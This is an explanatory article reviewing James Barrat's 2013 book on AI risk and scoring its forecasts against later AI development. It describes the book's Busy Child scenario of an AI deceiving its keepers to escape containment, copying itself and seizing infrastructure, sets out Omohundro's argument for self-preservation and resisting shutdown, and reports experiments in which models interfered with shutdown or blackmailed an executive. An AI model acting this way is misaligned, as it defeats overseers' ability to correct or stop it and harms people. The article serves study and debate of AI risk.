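# James Barrat's "Our Final Invention" (2013) and how its predictions about AGI have held up

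## What did "Our Final Invention" argue, and which of its claims can be checked?

James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* is a 2013 book about the danger that artificial intelligence (AI) could pose to human survival. Barrat is an American documentary filmmaker who has worked for National Geographic, Discovery and PBS. He came to the subject in 2000, when he interviewed the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke for a television film about *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Kurzweil and Brooks were optimistic about intelligent machines, but Clarke thought that people would end up competing with them for survival and would lose. Barrat recalled in an interview for Smithsonian magazine's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us* that Clarke's view contradicted everything he had believed about AI, so he began questioning the people building it.

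Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, though writers differ on the exact threshold. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the most capable humans at nearly all of those tasks. Barrat treats AGI as a step towards ASI, and his book is mostly about how one would lead to the other. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network (a program whose behaviour comes from connection strengths learned from data) trained to predict text and then trained further to answer, reason and act. Today's chatbots and AI agents run on LLMs. Modern LLMs did not exist in 2013, so Barrat could not have asked whether they would lead to AGI.

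### I. J. Good's argument

The book's central idea is much older than the book. I. J. Good, an English statistician who broke German codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War, published it in 1965. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from the seventh chapter, quotes the passage and tells the story behind it. The argument has four steps:

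1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including a better one than they have just built.
4. The better machine could do the same again, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind.

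Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many writers leave out that condition when they quote him, and Barrat is right to restore it. It means that people would have to get the method of control from the machine rather than work it out themselves, and they could trust the answer only if the machine were already docile.

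Barrat calls Good's passage a proof, which is too generous. By definition, a machine that is better at design than its designers should be able to design a better machine than itself, as long as there is room for improvement. But the definition doesn't determine how big each improvement is, how long it takes, or whether later ones are as easy to find as the first. Good's timing was also poor. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes his view that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

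Good opened his 1965 paper by declaring that human survival depended on building the machine early, but he later changed his mind. When the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998, he wrote a playful biographical note in the third person. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, but years later Good's longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave Barrat a copy. In the note, Good suspected that "survival" in his old opening sentence should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. The note is a good find for a biographer but adds little to the argument, because Good gave one reason for expecting a different outcome from the explosion and said nothing new about whether or how fast it would happen.

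### The Busy Child and its arithmetic

Barrat opens the book with a story about Good's intelligence explosion. An AI that its makers call the Busy Child is running on a supercomputer that Barrat estimates is about twice as fast as a human brain. It repeatedly rewrites its own program, and each rewrite takes minutes and makes it 3% more intelligent. Its makers expect an explosion, so they have disconnected it from the internet. The AI passes human level, and in two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any human.

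The Busy Child then tries to escape. Barrat draws here on the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who expects goal-seeking systems to have "basic drives" such as self-preservation, because a machine cannot reach its goal if someone has switched it off. The Busy Child might promise its keepers riches, or protection from a rival country's AI. It might pretend to have broken down so that somebody connects it to a network to find out what went wrong. Once free, it could hide copies of itself across the internet, seize control of power and water systems, and persuade people to build microscopic factories that copy themselves and take the world apart for raw material. The waste heat would kill anyone who survived the factories. Barrat says the machine would feel no ill will at any stage and would only want to use the atoms for something else.

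Some of the numbers in Barrat's story are inconsistent, though this doesn't affect his argument. He says the factories double in number every minute and a half and pass 68 billion after ten hours. But reaching 68 billion takes only 36 doublings, or 54 minutes at that speed. Ten hours would be right if each doubling took about 17 minutes.

If each rewrite adds 3%, the Busy Child needs 234 rewrites to pass a thousandfold gain. Two days contain 2,880 minutes, so it must finish a rewrite about every 12 minutes. That agrees with Barrat's "minutes", so the story is internally consistent.

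But suppose that improvements get slightly harder to find, so that each gain is 1% smaller than the last (3%, then 2.97%, then 2.94%, and so on). After the same two days and 234 rewrites, the machine is about 15 times as intelligent as when it started, and it never gets past about 20 times, however long it runs. The shrinking gains add up to a finite total of 3 (0.03 divided by 0.01), and compounding that total in small steps gives a factor of a little under e³, or about 20. If each gain is smaller than the last by more than about 0.43%, the machine never becomes a thousand times as intelligent as when it started.

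The assumption could also be wrong in the other direction. A cleverer machine might be a better programmer, and if each gain were 1% *larger* than the last, 123 rewrites would be enough and the whole explosion would take about a day. The arithmetic therefore leaves an explosion possible, but it shows that the thousandfold result depends on assuming that returns do not diminish, or diminish extremely slowly, and the story includes no evidence for that. Peter (2014), in a Bayesian Investor blog review also titled *Our Final Invention*, called superintelligence within hours the book's weakest claim. Many people who had worked on AGI thought it too improbable to spend time on, and in Peter's view Barrat gave them no reason to reconsider.

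The meaning of "3% more intelligent" is also somewhat unclear. The Busy Child measures itself with IQ tests, but an IQ score places a person relative to other people, so multiplying it by 1.03 doesn't make sense.

A machine that stopped improving at twenty times human level could still outwit its guards. The growth rate affects how long people have to notice and react, and much of the terror of the Busy Child scenario comes from their having only two days.

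### The conclusion and its first readers

After the story, Barrat concludes that AI could drive humanity to extinction, and that this outcome is "likely if we do not begin preparing very, very carefully now". This conditional forecast is hard to score because Barrat attached no probability or date to it and did not say how much preparation would be enough. If ASI arrives and people survive, a defender can always reply that they must have prepared enough. Human survival up to December 2026 does not count against Barrat either, since the forecast is about what happens once machines are far more capable than people.

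The most substantial early review, *Our Final Invention* on Scientific American's blog network, recommended the book. Its author, Seth Baum, studies global catastrophic risks and was open about his reasons to be kind. He knew Barrat personally, had received a free advance copy, and was an unpaid adviser to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the book discusses heavily. The book also cites his research. Baum praised the book's explanations but found its remedies thin, and he did not share Barrat's certainty. Most AI researchers at the time dismissed the idea of an AI takeover, and Baum argued only that even a small chance of a catastrophe this large deserves serious attention.

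Peter was harsher, complaining that Barrat was "insufficiently curious" about why so many people who claimed expertise in AI disagreed. Peter thought Barrat dismissed the critics as unable or unwilling to think clearly, when many of them had considered some other step in the reasoning and rejected it. The complaint looks fair, at least on the speed of the intelligence explosion. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The New Yorker*, questioned a different step, the claim that any sufficiently complex goal-driven system will have drives such as self-preservation.

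### Sorting the claims

Barrat's individual claims about who would build AGI, how, when, and with what dangers are easier to check than his conclusion. But the statements in and around the book come from several people, and it would be unfair to judge Barrat on all of them.

A claim counts as Barrat's own forecast if he made it in his own voice, in the book or in an interview about it. That includes ideas he borrowed and endorsed, such as Omohundro's drives. Claims he attributed to other people without endorsing them count only as reports of their hopes or opinions. Examples are Kurzweil's estimate that laptops would have the raw processing power of a human brain by about 2020, which Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes* includes among the book's passages, and the answers that Barrat and the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel collected from conference participants, which AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey*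 summarises. Jacket copy is advertising, so it counts only where Barrat repeated it. The Busy Child is an illustration, so its two days are not a forecast, although Barrat did say in his own voice that ASI would come "shortly after" AGI.

The dates need the most care, because some come from Barrat and others from his publisher. In the book, Barrat wrote that someone would create AGI "someday soon, perhaps within your lifetime", which for a young reader could mean the 2080s. He also reported that some AI makers hoped to get there in a little more than a decade. The blurb on publisher Macmillan's page for *Our Final Invention* makes the bolder claim that AI could match and then surpass human intelligence "in as little as a decade". That date is partly Barrat's, since he used the same words to Smithsonian magazine when he asked readers to imagine half a dozen companies and nations with such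 machines. He was not making a forecast there, however, and elsewhere in the interview he said only "in this century". The boldest date, that current developments could lead to catastrophe "within the next few years", comes from the publisher's summary in a library record for Barrat's *Our final invention* (2013).

| Question | Claim | Whose claim it is |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Google, IBM, smaller companies, and government and military agencies are racing to build AGI, mainly for profit | Barrat's own, to Smithsonian magazine |
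| How | "Cognitive architectures", designed sets of modules meant to reproduce human thinking as a whole, will reach human level | Hope of their makers, reported by Barrat |
| How | Neural networks will probably play a big part in AGI, and will be black boxes whose inner workings nobody understands | Barrat's own |
| How | Machines will become better than people at AI research, then improve themselves very quickly | Barrat's own, to Smithsonian magazine |
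| When | AGI perhaps within the reader's lifetime, and ASI shortly after | Barrat's own |
| When | AGI in a little more than a decade | Hope of some AI makers, reported by Barrat |
| When | Human-level AI in as little as a decade | Jacket copy from Macmillan, repeated by Barrat as a possibility |
| When | Catastrophe within the next few years | Publisher's summary only |
| Dangers | Self-improving machines will resist being switched off and will gather resources | Barrat's own, following Omohundro |
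| Dangers | Criminal uses of AI and AI-related mistakes will come before AGI does | Barrat's own, to Smithsonian magazine |
| Dangers | The most advanced AI will go into weapons, which will eventually turn on people | Barrat's own, to Smithsonian magazine |
| Dangers | Extinction is likely without very careful preparation | Barrat's own, and conditional |

The table omits a line that readers like to quote from the book, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence," because Barrat didn't write it. Goodreads lists it under the book's title but credits it to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. It opens the abstract of Vinge's 1993 essay, and the next sentence, about the end of the human era, matches Barrat's subtitle. Scoring the line as Barrat's would move its deadline from 2023 to 2043. Vinge also gave a more exact range,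 writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

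## Was he right about who would build AGI, how and when?

### The organisations Barrat named

In the first chapter of his book, Barrat listed Cycorp, Google, Novamente, Numenta, Self-Aware Systems, Vicarious Systems and DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) among the organisations behind cognitive architectures. He told Smithsonian magazine that AGI was "job number one" for Google, IBM, DARPA, the National Security Agency and smaller companies like Vicarious and "Deep Thought". Deep Thought was a 1980s chess computer, and no well-known AGI company had that name in 2013. Barrat may have meant DeepMind, a London start-up that Google bought in January 2014.

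| Organisation | What it was doing around 2013 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Cycorp | Writing common-sense knowledge by hand, as logical rules | Remained a small company; its founder, Douglas Lenat, died in 2023 |
| Novamente | Developing Ben Goertzel's cognitive architecture | Goertzel moved on to an open-source successor, OpenCog |
| Numenta | Imitating pattern recognition in the brain's cortex | Kept studying the cortex; started the open-source Thousand Brains Project in 2024 |
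| Self-Aware Systems | Steve Omohundro's venture in self-improving software | Released no AGI; Omohundro turned to mathematically provable safety |
| Vicarious | Trying to write software that learns like a person | Google's parent company bought it in 2022 and divided its staff between robotics and DeepMind |
| IBM | Turning Watson, its *Jeopardy!* champion, into a medical adviser | Sold Watson's health business in 2022; now makes mostly small language models for businesses |
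| DARPA | Paying outside researchers | Still pays outside researchers; has released no leading model |
| NSA | Mining communications data | Has no publicly known leading model |
| Google | Hiring Ray Kurzweil and buying AI start-ups | One of the three leading developers |

Goertzel at least stayed in the field. By 2020, when he appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Ben Goertzel*), he had founded SingularityNET and become chief scientist at the company behind the Sophia robot.

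In December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese companies, such as Moonshot AI with its Kimi models, make the best models whose weights anyone can download. Google is the only one of these companies on Barrat's lists. He couldn't have named OpenAI or Anthropic, which were founded in 2015 and 2021, after his book came out, but the specialist AGI firms he did name had almost no part in later AI development.

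Barrat did better at predicting what kind of organisation would build AGI. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *When will we get our robot overlords?*, polled people at an Oxford conference on machine intelligence, who thought the most likely builders were industry, academia, and the military or government. Barrat correctly put companies and profit first. He predicted that human-level intelligence at the price of a computer would be the most lucrative commodity in history. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together were already earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026.

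Barrat was right about Google but largely for the wrong reason. He told Science Book a Day that Google had hired Kurzweil to reverse-engineer the brain and create AGI, and he called this "the Manhattan Project of intelligent machines". Kurzweil's team ended up working on language features such as suggested replies in Gmail. Google's big contributions came from other groups. In 2017 eight of its researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's LLMs, including those of Google's competitors. DeepMind showed how well a neural network could learn by trial and error, most famously at the board game Go, and now makes Google's Gemini models.

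In the same interview, Barrat said the European Union had just given a billion euros to the Blue Brain project. The grant was actually for a related effort, the Human Brain Project, which ended in 2023 without simulating a whole human brain.

Barrat also expected secrecy. He said that Google and IBM would not want to share their secrets, and that the US Defense Department would not open its laboratories to China. After interviewing him, Miller (2013) wrote in *Artificial intelligence*, published in *The Washington Post*, that the Pentagon and the Chinese were "already quietly engaged" in an arms race. Miller added that IBM was open about its plans for Watson, while Google wasn't talking.

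For most of the following decade, AI developers were surprisingly open about their work. Google published the transformer in full, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Companies became more secretive once they had money to protect. OpenAI withheld the size and training details of GPT-4 in 2023, and the leading companies now have stronger models than those they sell. Chinese developers, by contrast, released their models' weights for free.

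There is also no public sign that any government has built a leading model itself. The Pentagon has instead become a customer, awarding Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. A secret state project could exist, but it would need enormous numbers of chips and many specialists from a small pool, which would be hard to hide. The race among companies and the rivalry between the United States and China are real, but Barrat's picture of government agencies building AGI themselves looks wrong so far.

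### Designed minds and trained networks

People who build cognitive architectures start from a theory of the mind. If their theory is that thinking requires a memory, a planner and a reasoning system, they build each part and connect them. Barrat gave the example of the neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg, who worked out what different regions of the cerebral cortex do, made a neural network to model each region, and was exploring how to link them.

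Specialists at the time mostly expected something like this. Seth Baum, who later reviewed Barrat's book for Scientific American, and colleagues surveyed 21 people at the AGI-09 conference. According to AI Impacts' summary, *AGI-09 Survey*, a strong majority thought designs combining several techniques were more likely to be critical to human-level AI than any single technique.

The developers of LLMs need much less theory about how minds work. They train a model in roughly three stages:

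1. **Text prediction.** The developers split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its error on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that really came next. If *p* was a quarter, the error is 1.39; if *p* was a half, it is 0.69. A procedure called backpropagation works out how each of the network's billions of connection strengths contributed to the error, and the training program nudges each one in the direction that reduces it. This happens over trillions of tokens.
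2. **Imitation and human preference.** The developers train the network further on examples of good answers. People, or other models, then compare pairs of its answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely.
3. **Reinforcement learning on tasks.** The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics exercises or programs with tests. The training strengthens whatever patterns of reasoning led to correct answers.

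The network learns grammar, arithmetic and planning because they help it predict text or solve problems, not because anyone writes a module for them. In about 2020, developers found that the prediction error falls smoothly and predictably as they add connections, text and computing power, which gave companies a reason to spend billions of dollars on scaling up.

A supporter of cognitive architectures could answer that today's AI agents are partly designed, since developers surround an LLM with stored notes, search tools and other copies of itself. Todd counts this "agent scaffolding" as one of four drivers of progress, along with text prediction, reinforcement learning and giving a model longer to think. But the scaffolding is fairly thin, and the trained network still does the reasoning.

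So the route that Barrat's AGI makers hoped for did not lead to today's systems. His own remark that neural networks would "likely play a big role" in AGI held up much better. He also described how programmers train them on massive amounts of data. The remark did not take much foresight in 2013, when neural networks were already winning image-recognition contests, and today's systems did not come from Numenta or Vicarious, the companies he mentioned in support. Neural networks were still a better bet than most of the architectures in his first chapter.

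He was also broadly right that neural networks are black boxes. Anyone with a copy of an LLM can read all its connection strengths, but can't tell from them why it gave a particular answer. Barrat overstated the point when he wrote that nobody understands what happens inside and that the output can't ever be predicted. Researchers have since found some of the internal patterns that represent particular concepts, and have changed a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening them. But they are still far from being able to check a whole model, so Barrat's practical worry, that nobody could verify such a system as safe, still holds.

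### How much computing it took

Barrat put the Busy Child on a supercomputer running at 36.8 petaflops, or 36.8 million billion operations a second. At that speed, its two-day intelligence explosion takes about 6.4 × 10²¹ operations.

The cost of training an LLM is roughly six operations per connection per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion connections and learned from 300 billion tokens:

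6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations

Training GPT-3 took about fifty times as much computation as the Busy Child used, yet GPT-3 often failed at simple arithmetic. Training runs have since grown much larger. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Running nonstop, the Busy Child's supercomputer would have needed about 100 days to train GPT-3 and more than 400 years to train Grok 4.

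The comparison is rough, because the Busy Child had already been partly developed before the two days began, and Barrat gave no figure for that. Running a finished model also takes far less computation than training one. GPT-3 needs about 350 billion operations per token, so the same supercomputer could in principle generate 100,000 tokens a second with it. Barrat's hardware may therefore be plenty for running a human-level AI but far too small to create one by today's methods.

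Barrat's Busy Child gets smarter by rewriting its program, but the program that runs an LLM is short, and most of the model's ability is in its trained connections. In the twelve minutes each rewrite takes, the Busy Child can do less than a ten-thousandth of the computing that went into training GPT-3. An LLM in its position would have to find a way to train with far less computing before it could improve itself that fast.

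Barrat made the opposite mistake about data, overestimating how much an AI would learn from. The Busy Child had collected "exabytes" from the internet, and one exabyte is a billion billion characters. Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, or around 60 trillion characters. A single exabyte is more than 16,000 times that. His general idea of an AI that learns from much of what people have put online was a good guess.

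### The dates

In 2011 Barrat and Goertzel emailed two questions to people who had registered for AGI-11, a conference of AGI researchers. AI Impacts records 60 replies from more than 200 registrations. One question asked when AGI, "however I define it", would arrive. Wait But Why (2015), a popular blog, printed the breakdown:

| When AGI would arrive | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| By 2030 | 42% |
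| By 2050 | 25% |
| By 2100 | 20% |
| After 2100 | 10% |
| Never | 2% |

(With 60 replies, these shares work out at 25, 15, 12, 6 and 1 people, one short of the total, so there must be a small error somewhere.) The other question asked whether AGI would be a net positive for humankind, with only "true" or "false" as possible answers. About 85% chose "true", so most of Barrat's sample did not share his pessimism.

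Fewer than a third of those registered for the conference replied, and people who go to a conference on AGI have usually already decided that AGI is close enough to be worth working on. AI Impacts made the same objection to the AGI-09 survey, calling its participants "highly selected for being optimistic" about timing.

But the bias may be smaller than it sounds. Around the time the book came out, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled several groups about when machines would be able to do most human jobs. According to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, people from AGI conferences and a group of leading AI researchers both gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance. For a 90% chance, the AGI group gave 2065 and the leading researchers gave 2075.

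The bolder date, "in as little as a decade", is ambiguous. Taken literally, it is a lower bound, so the absence of AGI in 2023 does not refute it. It would be wrong only if AGI had come sooner or if there had never been a real chance of AGI by 2023, and nobody can test the second condition. Read as a forecast that AGI would arrive by 2023, it was wrong. GPT-4, the best-known model of that year, could pass many professional exams but could not reliably complete tasks that take a skilled programmer an hour. Barrat had imagined half a dozen companies and nations with human-level machines. By the end of 2023, about that many companies had capable chatbots, but none was human-level and no nation had built its own.

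Perkins, reviewing the book for *Science News*, gave its timing as mid-century, "maybe within a decade, some researchers say". That is a fairer summary of Barrat's position than the jacket copy. Forecasts are still worded this loosely. In *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026), Croxton reported experts saying that superintelligent AI could arrive "as soon as next year".

Researchers asked in 2023 did not think AGI was close. In October of that year, ten years after the book came out, 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues were surveyed. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, and a 10% chance that they would by 2027. But their 50% date for all occupations becoming fully automatable was 2116. A machine that is better at every task ought to be able to do every job, so it is hard to see how both answers could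 be right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats this 69-year gap as a sign of how strongly a question's wording affects the answer.

A more recent expert panel gave a similar date under a demanding definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, said 2047. Combining the experts'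 two medians gives very roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

Such panels have recently been too cautious, at least about what AI can do on tests. Todd compared forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026 and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress, with superforecasters among the worst. Todd had predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. That was higher than most forecasts, but the top score had reached 94% by September. The panels did better on the economy, where most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now.

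Some forecasters have responded by moving their dates earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Coding counts as fully automated in this forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

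Barrat's own forecast, AGI "perhaps within your lifetime", would hold whichever of these forecasters is right, because even the expert panel's date of 2050 is within the lifetimes of many people who read his book in 2013.

### Whether AGI is already here

By some standards that people took seriously in 2013, it is. Perkins mentioned the Turing test, which a computer passes by fooling people into thinking it is human. The psychologists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73% of the time. The median participant in the AGI-09 survey gave a 50% chance of a machine passing by 2040. The survey's organisers encouraged participants who asked to assume an hour-long test, because they suspected that chatbots might trick their way through a five-minute one.

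Mathematics is a much more impressive case. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. By his account, AI seems to have solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds more important open problems. If mathematics were the only measure of intelligence, machines would now be past the human level.

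The answer is different under definitions based on jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation. Its panel's median date for such a system was 2050, so most of its experts probably didn't think one already existed. AI has also had no large effect on employment so far, as Todd notes, which suggests that no such system exists yet. This is weaker evidence, because employers can be slow to adopt new tools and the definition allows AI to cost up to five times as much as a person. Still, AGI has to cover nearly all intellectual tasks, and success in mathematics alone can't show that a system does.

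To show what AGI would mean in practice, Barrat asked readers of Smithsonian magazine to imagine thousands of "PhD quality brains" working around the clock on drug development, cancer research and weapons. Companies can now run something close to this in mathematics. Drug development and cancer research also need experiments and trials, which take time no matter how many brains are planning them.

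## Have the self-improvement and the dangers he described appeared?

### AI that helps to build AI

Barrat predicted that machines would become better than people at AI research and would then improve themselves very quickly. In his Busy Child story, a single machine does this in two days by rewriting its own program. AI companies now use AI to build better AI, but more slowly and under human direction. Thousands of copies of a model write code and run experiments, people review the results, and some months later the company has a new model, while the old one remains unchanged.

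The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from no more than about 1% early in the year. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work on a scale from Epoch AI. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work but was not fully autonomous in any of it, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story published by KSL. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main research platform at any one time.

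If the 26% of the work that Claude led had taken no time, and everything else had taken as long as before, research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true figure could be higher because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or lower because work led by an AI still takes time. Anthropic judged in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but had probably not doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

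Barrat's condition was that machines be *better* than people at AI research, which may depend more on choosing what to try next than on how much code they write. Anthropic tested Claude's choices of next step at difficult points in real research sessions. They held up against the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That is a fast improvement, but the test is narrow, because choosing one good step is easier than running a research programme for a year.

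In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) described no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The lab's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed its newest model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet the proportion of code changes written mostly by AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). People still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of the changes. This is good evidence that AI can write nearly all of a company's code without the company's AI progress speeding up much.

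In November, however, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. His account can be reconciled with the October report, which was about the trend in progress. He was using the term for AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors, which can be useful without making progress faster than its previous trend. He was also speaking after the lab had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, and a company can release models faster without making each one a bigger advance.

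### A sudden fall in prediction error

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published 13 models' prediction error on OpenAI code they had not seen, measured at the end of the text-prediction stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the data for METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They fitted two straight lines and found that the error had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

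The error is an average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gives the correct next token, so a fall of 0.156 multiplies the typical *p* by e^0.156, or about 1.17. The annual growth in that probability had therefore risen from about 2% to 17%.

This change is real and it matters, but it has ordinary explanations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, pointed out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up this stage of training. Once it solved the problem, two years of human research and a backlog of unused computing power could have improved its models all at once. The scores give this some support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, while GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, a much larger model from early 2025. Part of the steep rise therefore only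 returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached. Mowshowitz also mentioned a worry that the graph's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, since the test set was small, but he doubted this.

Prediction error also doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise on tasks. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same prediction error even though o3 scored 149 on a general capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. The opposite seems to have happened in 2026, when prediction error broke from its trend but two capability indexes did not. On 5 December, METR researchers suggested that this mismatch could arise because models differ in how well they use long outputs. This is still a hypothesis, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s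 perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) notes.

Anthropic's models began improving faster on a capability index in late 2025, and many people credited AI coding agents. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggested a simpler explanation, that Anthropic may have gotten a one-off benefit from reasoning models a year after OpenAI did. OpenAI's models had made a similar jump, to about twice their earlier rate of improvement, when the company introduced reasoning models in 2024, and coding agents were too weak then to have caused it.

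An intelligence explosion requires each advance to make the next one come sooner, several times in a row. The Next Web reports that the length of task AI can complete reliably used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. If the doubling time stays at four months, a thousandfold increase (ten doublings) takes 40 months. If each doubling takes only 80% as long as the last, the same increase takes about 18 months, and in theory the doublings would become infinitely fast after 20 months. The two cases look almost the same after only one or two doublings at the new pace.

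So none of these figures settles whether an explosion has begun. Anthropic measured who does the work, DeepMind measured its own trend, and OpenAI's data cover one stage of training. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that an extreme scenario may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, partly because outsiders depend on what the companies choose to publish.

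Barrat was right that AI would do AI research, and he said so when few people outside a small community took the idea seriously. The timetable in his Busy Child scenario looks badly wrong about how self-improvement starts. His actual prediction was that improvement becomes very fast once machines surpass human researchers, and we can't judge that yet because they have not clearly done so.

### Omohundro's four drives

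Barrat told Smithsonian magazine that self-improving machines would "beg, borrow, steal and worse" to get what they needed. He took the reasoning from Steve Omohundro, who argued that almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable machine the same four drives. Omohundro liked to use a chess-playing machine as an example, because winning at chess sounds so harmless:

1. Efficiency: the machine wins more games if it wastes less time, memory and energy, so it has a reason to improve its own program.
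2. Self-preservation: it wins no games after someone has switched it off. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because a future version that didn't care about chess would win fewer games.
3. Resources: with more computers and more money, it can search more moves.
4. Creativity: new ideas may help it to win, or to satisfy the other three drives.

A machine could resist being switched off even if nobody programmed it to fear death. Suppose it achieves its goal with probability *p* if it keeps running and *q* if someone switches it off, and that resisting lowers its chance of success by *c*. It does better by resisting whenever *p* − *q* is greater than *c*. For most goals *p* is much larger than *q*, so a machine that can calculate this, and has a way to resist that keeps *c* small, will resist.

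But the argument fails when the inequality does not hold. If another machine will pursue the same goal equally well, *p* and *q* are about equal and there is nothing to gain by resisting. If part of the goal is to let people switch the machine off, resisting defeats that part of the goal, so *c* is large. The argument also applies only to systems that choose actions by their expected consequences, which may be a poor description of a network trained to imitate text.

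Gary Marcus objected in 2013 on more empirical grounds, pointing out that existing AI showed no sign of trying to preserve itself or gather resources. He conceded that machines' goals could change as they became smarter, and thought Barrat was right to raise the question. Marcus was correct about the AI of 2013, but this was weak evidence against Omohundro's argument, because a program that doesn't model the possibility of being switched off won't act to prevent it, whatever its goal is.

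### Experiments on shutdown and replacement

LLMs do know about off switches, so researchers can now test the prediction. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research gave models a series of simple math problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they could finish. In an early version, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow it. In the full study, the highest rate for any combination of model and wording was 97%.

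The rates varied greatly with the wording. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, two Google DeepMind researchers, suspected that the models were confused about which of two instructions mattered more. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) they told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. This is a strong objection to calling the behaviour a survival instinct. It is less of an objection to Omohundro's argument that machines will resist shutdown when it gets in the way of their goal, because the clearer instruction changed the goal.

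In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies. Each model managed email at a fictional company, where it learned that an executive planned to replace it and had an embarrassing secret. When the replacement also threatened the goal the researchers had given the model, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs.

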